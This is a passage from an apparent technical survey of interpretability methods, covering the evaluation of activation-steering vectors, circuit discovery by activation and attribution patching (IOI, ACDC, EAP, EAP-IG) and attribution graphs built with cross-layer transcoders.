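The differences have the same lengths in both sets, but the incoherent ones largely cancel, so their steering vector is a third as long. The last incoherent difference points away from the mean, so steering would probably move the answer to that question the wrong way. Braun saw the same cancellation in the real model. For the most steerable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least steerable, it was more than four times as long.

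The other predictor is class separation. Braun projected the positive and negative activations onto the steering direction and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(var₊ + var₋))

If the two means are 1 and −1, d′ is 4 when each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 1 when each has a standard deviation of 2. In the second case, the groups overlap so much that no constant shift works for most of the activations. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher separation were each associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple separability measures correlate with steerability across model families, after controlling for the main confounders.

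Braun tried seven kinds of training prompt, with and without explicit instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. No kind clearly outperformed the others, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one were usually hard to steer with the rest. Braun concludes that a single constant vector is too simple for some behaviours. That may be right, but Braun tested only one layer of one model, and some of the 36 behaviours might be easier to steer at another layer.

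Neither predictor is very informative about a single prompt. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, cite work in which separation did not consistently match steering outcomes, and offer a reason why prompts differ. Each prompt has an ideal direction, which leads from the current activation to one that expresses the concept fluently. A general steering vector has one component along that direction and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular component can help or hinder, depending on which other concepts it brings in. Because a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same difference vector, so that vector alone is not enough to determine whether the perpendicular component will help.

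They tested this by shrinking the part across. In Gemma-2B-IT, the concept then appeared only at higher doses, but the text stayed coherent for longer. They also checked whether prompts with similar difference vectors respond at similar doses, and found no relationship (a correlation of −0.034). Several studies cited by Fan and colleagues report that one fixed dose can be too weak for some inputs and too strong for others. Agreement and separation help researchers decide whether a behaviour is worth trying to steer, but they still have to measure the effect on individual prompts.

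### Many vectors with the same effect

Braun's seven kinds of prompt also produced quite different vectors for the same behaviour, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.86, and yet those vectors performed about equally well. This is awkward for anyone who wants to call one of them the model's representation of the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector even in principle. At small doses the logits change almost linearly:

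logits(h + αv) ≈ logits(h) + αJv

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each coordinate of the activation. If Jn = 0 for some nonzero vector n, then J(v + cn) = Jv for any number c, so adding any multiple of n to v doesn't change its effect on the output. Such vectors exist whenever the rank of J is less than the number of dimensions of the activation, which means that small changes in some directions don't affect the later layers' output.

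In the earlier three-number example, a later component had the weights (1, 0, 0.5), and the steering vector (2, 0, −1) raised its readout by 1.5. The vectors (2, 7, −1), (1.5, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3) raise it by the same amount, although the last two are perpendicular. A real model has many readouts, which leaves much less freedom to change the vector without changing any of them. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so n would need to have no effect with any of the prompts.

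How much freedom remains is an empirical question. Venkatesh and Kurapath built vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They added random perpendicular vectors to each and had classifiers score the resulting text. Their measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. It averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They then compared each mean-difference vector with the first principal component of the same activations, the direction in which those activations vary most. The cosines between the two ran from −0.54 to 0.32, but the scores never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. (Two vectors can also score alike because neither does much, so a comparison like this should always include the unsteered model.)

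The logits differ more than the classifier scores, so vectors that are interchangeable on a formality score can evidently produce quite different predictions. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed Qwen's logits for formality by 40.9, compared with 43.7 for steering itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding the perpendicular vector changes the logits less than swapping the steering vector for a random one, with ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. But the swap moves the activation √2 times as far, so a ratio of 0.71 would arise even if every direction mattered equally, and four of the five Qwen traits have ratios of 0.71 to 0.73.

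Venkatesh and Kurapath also acknowledge that they did not directly check whether the directions they count as inert lie in the null space of J. Their argument still holds against the common inference that a vector is the honesty direction because it raises an honesty score. If several vectors raise the score equally, the score is no reason to single one out. They stress that the limitation is "representational, not functional", so it does not count against steering as a means of control.

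### Following the letter instead of the meaning

A vector can also have a large effect on something other than its intended target. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking on a boat is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. They built vectors from prompts in which A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they kept each vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for.

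Suppose the vector is meant to push answers from "taboo" towards "expected", and the new prompt lists "expected" as A. Steering will make A more likely if its effect follows the meaning, or C if it follows the old letter. The table gives the change in the log-probability of the target label relative to the starting label, averaged over four models and three such contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

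| Meaning of A / B / C | Effect by old letter | Effect by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

The two explanations cannot be told apart using the original letters, which are all an ordinary evaluation would have tested. Under all five new assignments, the old letter had a larger effect than the intended meaning, and in two of them the vector pushed away from that meaning. Further tests varied the order of the options and replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3. The effect depended more on the symbol's place in its sequence (third, for C, Z or 3) than on its row on the page, and it weakened when the symbols changed.

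Gao, Peng and colleagues looked for the part of the vector responsible by computing which small changes to the activation most affect the choice between letters. Just 4 to 16 directions, depending on the model, captured most of this sensitivity. They split each steering vector into a part within those directions and a perpendicular remainder, and injected the two separately. The first part contains 15.4% of the vector's squared norm and produced 96.3% of the old-letter effect, while the remainder, with the other 84.6%, produced 1.0%.

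The result did not hold on Social Chemistry 101, where the model judges actions as bad, ok or good. There, meaning had the larger effect under all five new assignments. The dataset may not be the reason, because these vectors were also applied at a different dose and, in three of the four models, at an earlier layer. Layer does seem to matter. On NormBank, meaning also had the larger effect halfway through the network, and the old letter had the larger effect only in later layers. In Qwen, meaning had the larger effect in the NormBank test that also varied symbols and row order, and on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

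Building the vector under all six assignments and averaging the results partly fixes this problem. Averaging reduced the letter's advantage in every model and reversed it in Llama and Gemma, though a little remained in Mistral. It also cut the gain under the original letters from 4.62 to 1.26, but most of the original gain had presumably come from the letter. Not all contrastive vectors have this fault. When Gao, Peng and colleagues swapped the letters in tests of Panickssery and colleagues' published hallucination and refusal directions, the effects stayed at 0.94 to 1.10 times their original size.

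### Controls with a matched budget

Any large disturbance can change an answer, so investigators usually compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. Length is a poor measure of dose, however, because two equally long vectors can disturb a model by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match vectors by their side effects instead. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

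KL(p‖q) = Σ p(token) · log[p(token) / q(token)]

Here p holds the unsteered model's next-token probabilities and q the steered model's. The divergence is 0 if p and q are identical. If steering moves two equally likely tokens to probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, the divergence is about 0.10. It is "off-target" because Luo and colleagues compute it on neutral prompts unrelated to the behaviour. They scale each vector until its off-target divergence is between 0.09 and 0.11 before measuring its effect on sycophancy.

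A contrastive anti-sycophancy vector in Qwen3-14B changed the logit contrast by 4.23 in the intended direction. None of 320 random directions matched this, nor did any of 320 directions drawn from the main axes of variation in the activations. But the random directions still produced 26.5% of the effect on average, and without a control, readers would have attributed that share to the sycophancy concept too.

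The third set of controls uses the same 128 pair differences as the real vector, but reverses each one with probability 1/2 before averaging. This should destroy the consistent link with sycophancy while keeping everything else about the construction. Four of these 320 sign-randomised vectors exceeded the real one, giving a p-value of (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = 0.016, which is above the 0.01 threshold that Luo and colleagues had fixed in advance.

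Many sign-randomised vectors still point roughly along the original. For example, if the coherent differences are (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), reversing the second changes the mean from (2, 0) to (0.67, −0.67), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the original. The new vector is shorter, but matching the KL budget scales it back up. Every combination of signs for these three differences gives a cosine with an absolute value of at least 0.71.

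More pairs do not cure this. Reversing signs at random shrinks the part along the original direction roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but it shrinks the whole vector at the same rate, so the cosine does not shrink. Its typical size is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the original direction at length 1 and rms is the root mean square. For the sycophancy vector A was 0.61, and the cosines had a measured standard deviation of 0.58. A quarter of the sign-randomised vectors had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the real vector were between 0.80 and 0.93. The more coherent the differences, the larger A becomes. The vectors likely to steer best are therefore the ones for which this control discriminates worst.

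Luo and colleagues let the failed test stand despite this, but they recommend publishing A and the cosines beside the p-value. They also plotted effect against alignment for all 960 control vectors, and those with a cosine of about 0.3 achieved 73% of the real vector's effect. The direction matters, since reversing the vector changed the effect from 4.23 to −3.90, but a fairly wide cone of directions around it works nearly as well, which fits the non-identifiability argument. The plot covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

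The full test also requires the least responsive questions to improve more than they do under the controls. The sycophancy vector failed this part against all three families of controls. Luo and colleagues ran positive controls because a test this strict might reject everything. A vector that switches the model from English to French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. One meant to reduce toxic language passed in DeepSeek but not in Qwen. So it is possible to pass the test, although these passes would not hold if its statistical assumptions were even slightly violated. Luo and colleagues also tested these vectors against a different version of the sign control, with equal numbers of pluses and minuses in each block. Equal numbers cancel whatever all the differences share, which probably made this version easier to beat, so these results are not directly comparable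 with the sycophancy result.

### Activations outside the normal range

At a high enough dose, steering produces activations unlike any that occurred during training. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models small shifts as keeping activations near the region typical of training, and large shifts as moving them outside it, where later layers decode them unreliably. Coherence can drop abruptly as the dose rises. In a Qwen3.5-27B experiment in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses passed a coherence threshold at a dose of 1, but only 63 passed at a dose of 3 and only 4 at a dose of 5.

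A steered model can produce coherent text even when its activations are not natural ones. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) examines vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task, and finds that they are much larger than the natural changes in its activations. In Llama, the correct vector had a normalised effect of 0.82, while four other directions of equal length had effects between −0.32 and 0.09, so the effect was specific to the correct vector. But when the answer labels changed meaning, the unsteered model followed the new meaning, while part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. A direction can therefore pass a good specificity control without recreating the state the model uses when it does the task unsteered.

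One precaution is to express the dose in natural units. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that a dose of 1 equals the distance between the average aligned and the average misaligned activation, which would make a dose of 5 visibly extreme. An ordinary dose can still produce an abnormal activation, because a value that is normal along one direction may be unusual in combination with the values along others. Side effects need checking too, and *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks, including AxBench, each cover only some of them.

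### When scores and free text disagree

Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy results differed between multiple-choice questions and free text, but the two sets of results came from different models. Gao, Peng and colleagues tested the published vectors in both formats on both Llama 2 chat models. In multiple-choice questions, the refusal vector strongly favoured the refusing option, by 3.76 in the larger model and 2.80 in the smaller, but it did not increase refusals in free text. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points on a ten-point scale. Hallucination was the only behaviour that increased in both formats. The free-text tests used larger doses, which might explain why sycophancy increased only there, but hardly explains why refusals did not.

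A steering vector that makes a model contradict users will seem to reduce sycophancy if every user in the test is wrong. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They tested Qwen and DeepSeek, scoring each model with two methods. In all four combinations, the vector raised the score for the correct answer when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered that score when the user was right, which looks more like general opposition to the user than a preference for truth.

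Three people then rated free-text answers about the same facts, and the results reversed. Qwen had the only combination that passed on scores, but steering increased how often it stated the correct fact to a mistaken user by only 1.6 percentage points. DeepSeek had failed on scores, but its rate rose by 17.2 points, with no loss when the user was right. The test was small, with only 64 facts and answers capped at 64 tokens, but it shows that a pass or fail can depend on the format.

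Automated judges need checking as well. Luo and colleagues' judge scored 0.56 on a measure of agreement with their human raters, below the 0.80 they had required, so its ratings could not count as evidence. Gao, Peng and colleagues used a panel of three models, whose scores correlated at 0.93 with human ratings on 180 responses.

### A checklist

| Test | Failure it catches | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|
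| Report the effect on each new prompt and the share that reverses | A positive average that hides many wrong-way effects | Control |
| Score free text, with a judge checked against people | A gain in option scores that never reaches the model's writing | Control |
| Measure coherence and unrelated behaviours at each dose | Damage mistaken for the intended effect | Control |
| Include cases where the opposite response is right, such as a user who is correct | A blanket tendency, such as contradicting everyone | Both |
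| Reassign the answer letters with the vector fixed | A vector that promotes a symbol instead of a meaning | Both |
| Compare with random directions at the same off-target KL | An effect that any equal disturbance would have | Mechanism |
| Compare with sign-randomised vectors and publish their cosines | An effect owed to the construction, or a control too similar to the target | Mechanism |
| Run a positive control | A test so strict that nothing could pass | Any negative result |
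| Try other vectors that steer equally well | A claim that one direction is the concept | Mechanism |
| Compare steered activations with natural ones | An effect that exists only in states the model never reaches unaided | Mechanism |
| Remove the direction from unsteered runs | A direction that can cause the behaviour but normally doesn't | Mechanism |

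## Finding circuits by patching a model's components

A steering vector acts on the whole residual stream, so even one that works well doesn't show which attention heads and MLPs normally produce the behaviour. Circuit tracing tries to find those components and the connections between them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) divides this work into three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that elicit it and a metric for it. Next, they decide which units to treat as the model's parts, such as whole heads and MLPs. Then they patch these parts repeatedly, discarding whatever the behaviour doesn't need.

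### Patching one component at a time

The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI) and usually measure performance by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

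The clean prompt needs a corrupted partner that differs only in what the behaviour depends on. Here one can change the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. Patching then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's output with its saved clean value, and let the later layers recompute.
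4. Record the new logit difference, then repeat with the next component.

Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 after patching one head. The recovery score from the helium example is then (2.0 − (−1.0)) / (3.0 − (−1.0)) = 0.75, so restoring this head recovers three quarters of the gap between the two prompts. Scores can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and the scores of separate heads don't have to add up to 1, because each patch also changes what later heads receive.

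Patching only reveals components that handle the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" reveals the components that process the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian version reveals those that process the language. Patching misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, even if the answer depends heavily on it. In the IOI example, it misses the components that make the model expect a name at all.

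Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than other measures, because components add to logits in a roughly linear way. Probabilities are less linear, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch can raise the logit difference by damaging the model. A patch that left the model with no preference between the names would give a difference of 0, which in the example above scores (0 + 1)/4 = 0.25. It is therefore worth checking whether the logit of the right answer rose.

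### Restoring and removing

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to bring the behaviour back. One can also do the reverse and copy a corrupted activation into the clean run, which tests whether the behaviour survives without the component's usual contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions denoising and noising, and warn that they are not mirror images. Suppose a component C reads from two earlier components, A and B:

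| How C works | Restore only A in the corrupted run | Remove only A from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No change |

A search would miss A in the first case if it only restored components, and in the second if it only removed them. Restoring also makes late heads look more important than they are, as it does late layers, because their clean output already includes the results of everything that fed into them.

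The case in the table's second row occurs in real models. Some heads contribute little to a task until another head fails, and then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. A small drop therefore shows that the model can do the task without the head, not that the head was contributing little.

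Removing a head's output also means choosing a value to replace it. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and later components may depend on the head's usual average output. Using the head's average output over suitable prompts instead keeps whatever is constant across them. In the IOI task, averaging over sentences with unrelated names removes the information about which name the head was carrying but keeps the information that it was a name.

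### From components to connections

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a component, so it can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that affects it through another head. Path patching restricts the change to chosen connections. To test the connection from head A to head B, the experimenter computes what B would receive if A's output came from the other prompt and everything else reaching B stayed the same. B then runs on this altered input, and later layers run as usual.

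Suppose patching component A changes the answer, and component B reads from A. The signal might pass entirely through B, or A might write directly to the output while B only boosts or dampens the result. Patching A as a whole doesn't distinguish these cases. Patching just A's direct path to the output does, because it has an effect only in the second case.

### The indirect object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used path patching to work out how GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. On their prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name to the other one 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, probably because a comparison of two names ignores every other word the model might produce. Wang and colleagues themselves found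 that the right name had an average probability of just 49%.)

They started at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit difference fell. Replacing three heads in layers 9 and 10 caused the largest drops. They then looked for heads that affect where these three attend, and continued in this way back to the start of the sentence. This produced a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups. Head 9.6 below means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

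| Group | What the heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Carry this signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
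| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers (eight heads) | Take over if the name movers fail |

Together these heads list the names, drop any that occurs twice and output the one left over. Wang and colleagues checked the roles separately. To test whether the name movers copy names in general, they calculated what each would write if it attended perfectly to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

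They also tested whether the signal that keeps the name movers from copying "John" carries the name itself or the position where it first occurred. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads with activations from sentences with a different position signal caused at least 88% of the drop that came from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position caused less than 8%. These early heads therefore pass on where "John" first occurred rather than the name itself.

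Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers at once and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Path patching did not reveal the backups because it held the other heads fixed while measuring each direct effect, so the backups could not respond. They suspect that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, taught the model to cope with missing heads, but they did not test this.

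If the model relies on which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened 0.4% of the time. The prediction succeeded, although they admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

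The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout, and removing every MLP after the first layer destroys the behaviour. So the 26 heads can't do the task by themselves, and the account doesn't explain what the later MLPs contribute.

### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Because each component receives the outputs of all earlier ones through the residual stream, the graph for GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges even at this coarse level.

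ACDC starts at the output with the full graph and moves towards the input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time, replaces the edge's activation with its value from the corrupted prompt, and runs the model. It removes the edge permanently if

KL(full model ‖ graph without the edge) − KL(full model ‖ current graph) < τ

where KL is the divergence between next-token predictions introduced earlier and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. With τ = 0.05 and a current divergence of 0.20, an edge whose removal raises the divergence to 0.22 goes, and one that would raise it to 0.30 stays. The comparison is always with the current graph, so many small losses can add up. If two edges can stand in for each other, ACDC will tend to cut whichever it tests first and keep the other.

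Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on a task in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand, and recovered all five types of component in the known circuit. On the IOI task, it missed the negative name movers unless the threshold was very low.

The results also depend on the choice of replacement value. Two of the test cases were tiny transformers compiled from programs, so their correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used values from corrupted prompts. For language models, corrupted values are usually the better choice.

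### Estimating every edge with one gradient

Running the model once for every edge becomes slow as models grow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replace all these runs with an estimate, edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated change in the metric M on corrupting the edge is

EAP(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · ∂M/∂x_v

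Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of u on the clean and corrupted prompts, x_v is the input to v, and the gradient comes from the clean run. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change in v's input, and the formula extrapolates linearly from that to the corrupted value. Two forward passes give the outputs of every component and one backward pass gives all the gradients, which leaves one dot product to compute for each edge. Researchers then keep the edges with the largest absolute scores.

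The estimates can be poor. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large as the true effects. Yet keeping the top-scoring edges recovered published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Choosing a circuit only requires ranking the important edges near the top, and rough estimates may be accurate enough for that.

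EAP fails worst where the metric is flat. Suppose M depends on a single number x through M = min(x, 1), with x equal to 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting x lowers M from 1 to 0. But a small change in x around 3 doesn't change M, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0. If the metric is KL divergence from the clean run, every edge gets a score of 0, because the divergence is at its minimum on the clean run and its gradient there is 0.

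Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, average the gradient over several points between the two prompts instead. Their method, EAP-IG (for "integrated gradients"), mixes the token vectors of the clean prompt, e, with those of the corrupted prompt, e′:

EAP-IG(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/K) Σ ∂M/∂x_v, taken at the inputs e′ + (k/K)(e − e′) for k = 1, …, K

In the one-number example, five steps put x at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is −3 × 0.2 = −0.6. With ten steps the estimate is −0.9, close to the true value of −1.

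On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits reproduced the model's behaviour at least as well as EAP's. The gap was widest for tasks such as subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits failed completely until they included 1,000 edges, partly because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. On the IOI task, both methods' circuits levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, whereas circuits chosen by actually patching each edge quickly passed 80%.

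Other repairs target particular causes of error. *AtP* (2024) identifies two reasons why the estimate can miss an important component. First, the attention softmax may be saturated, with nearly all the attention on one token, so that small changes hardly affect it. The method therefore recomputes the softmax exactly. Second, large positive and negative effects may cancel out, so the method randomly drops some terms from the backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a score that flags heads whose estimates may be unreliable, and applies a second-order correction, which takes more compute, only to those heads.

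### What each method costs

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) timed three of these methods on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The times include two checks on each finished circuit, which makes the difference in speed between EAP and EAP-IG look smaller.

| Method | Passes for one prompt pair (32,491 edges) | Measured time |
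|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | About 32,500 forward | Not timed |
| ACDC | Up to about 32,500 forward, one after another | 3,322 s |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 66 s |
| EAP-IG with 5 steps | About 7 forward, 5 backward | 87 s |

Syed and colleagues also combined the methods, running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges EAP kept. This recovered the documentation circuit better than EAP alone.

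The methods above all start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a single network to prune circuits for twelve behaviours, then applied it unchanged to seven new ones. The network found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges that mostly contained the heads known from earlier work. A little extra training on each behaviour made the circuits smaller. The network still depends on EAP-IG to shortlist 3,000 edges, and a separate search for each behaviour still takes less compute and gives smaller circuits. For now, the result is mainly evidence that the search can be learned.

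### Circuits of single neurons

A whole MLP is a coarse unit, since it may do many unrelated things. Researchers who wanted finer units have usually turned to learned dictionaries, because single neurons often respond to several things. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that neurons work better than most people had assumed, provided one uses the MLP's hidden units, before the projection back to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP's output, after that projection. Using the hidden units instead made the circuits in Llama 3.1 8B about a hundred times smaller. This is likely because the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which makes individual hidden units meaningful in a way that the output's coordinates are not.

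They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which makes the model linear for the backward pass. It freezes the attention weights, the scaling factors and the gates inside the MLPs at their values on the current prompt, and halves the gradient wherever two varying quantities multiply. A neuron's score is its change in activation times this modified gradient. RelP takes one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients in their set-up.

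On subject–verb agreement ("The parents … are"), about 200 neurons reproduced the full model's behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them nearly eliminated it. This matched circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, which require training a dictionary that fails to reconstruct part of each activation. But even among the thousand highest-scoring neurons, reproducing 80% of the behaviour took around 100,000 edges, far too many for anyone to read.

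Arora and colleagues then asked the instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question that earlier researchers had traced with transcoders in a different model. They found 257 neurons with high scores and used automatically generated descriptions to choose 23 of them. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the groups, rescaling the activations changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Rescaling the sixth group, labelled "state", had no such effect.

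Rescaling a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but the six-part diagram leaves out more than 200 others that also scored highly. A neuron can be useful for tracing a computation without having a single clear meaning, so this result doesn't solve the problem of labelling neurons.

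### Toolkits

Until recently, each of these methods came with its own code. Researchers could read and overwrite activations with general libraries such as TransformerLens and NNsight, but they had to design the experiments themselves. Seth and colleagues' toolkit, CircuitKIT, builds on TransformerLens and provides thirteen discovery methods through one interface. Six of these have been tested on several model families, and the other seven only on GPT-2 and the IOI task.

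Its most practical addition may be help with writing prompt pairs, which is easy for IOI and hard for most behaviours people care about. A user supplies a table of examples and a template for each half of the pair. EAP subtracts activations position by position, so both prompts must have the same number of tokens, and by default the toolkit drops pairs that don't. The toolkit can also write the corrupted half, for instance by swapping one named person or place for another. Before the search, it can check whether the answers are single tokens and whether the model gets enough of them right. Two of the methods need only clean prompts, so they can be used on data with no natural counterpart.

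Patching a reward model, which scores responses during preference training, avoids the problem of finding input pairs because the model's data already pairs a preferred response with a rejected one. *reward-lens* (2026) uses the preferred response as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input, and supports patching in both directions.

Different methods can also give very different results on the same task. Seth and colleagues compared each method's 15 highest-scoring components on the IOI task with 15 heads from the published circuit. EAP and EAP-IG found 60% of those heads. ACDC found 13%, which Seth and colleagues attribute largely to forcing its list of edges into a fixed number of components. Contextual decomposition, one of the clean-only methods, found none, although its circuit reproduced the behaviour well. Twelve of its 15 components were MLPs, which Wang and colleagues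 had left running.

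## Tracing a single answer with attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs in a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight model. The question about Dallas that Arora and colleagues traced through single neurons comes from this paper. An attribution graph covers one prompt and one predicted token. It shows which features were active, how much each contributed to later features, and how much those contributed to the answer. It doesn't require a second prompt or an idea of what to vary between the two, as patching usually does, so it can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for. However, it describes a copy of the model, so researchers have to check what they find against the original.

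### Training a cross-layer transcoder

The method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It begins with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's features therefore replace the MLP's computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only rewrites an activation as a sum of features.

In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ are

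a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

The encoder E_ℓ holds the direction that each feature reads, and D_{k→ℓ} holds the vectors that the features of layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With y_ℓ for the true MLP output, training minimises

Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖D_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i})

where D_{ℓ,i} joins together everything that feature i of layer ℓ writes, and λ and c are constants the researcher sets. As in a sparse autoencoder, the two terms trade accuracy against sparsity. The difference is that tanh levels off at 1, so a strong feature costs hardly more than a moderately strong one, and the penalty comes close to counting active features.

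Ameisen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 300,000 to 30 million for Haiku. The research model's largest dictionary had an average of 88 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Haiku's largest had an average of 235 active features per token and an error of about 21.7%.

Letting features write to many layers makes the graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents every repetition as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed this path into features at layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model repeats the step, the graph doesn't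 show the repetition.

### A copy that matches on one prompt

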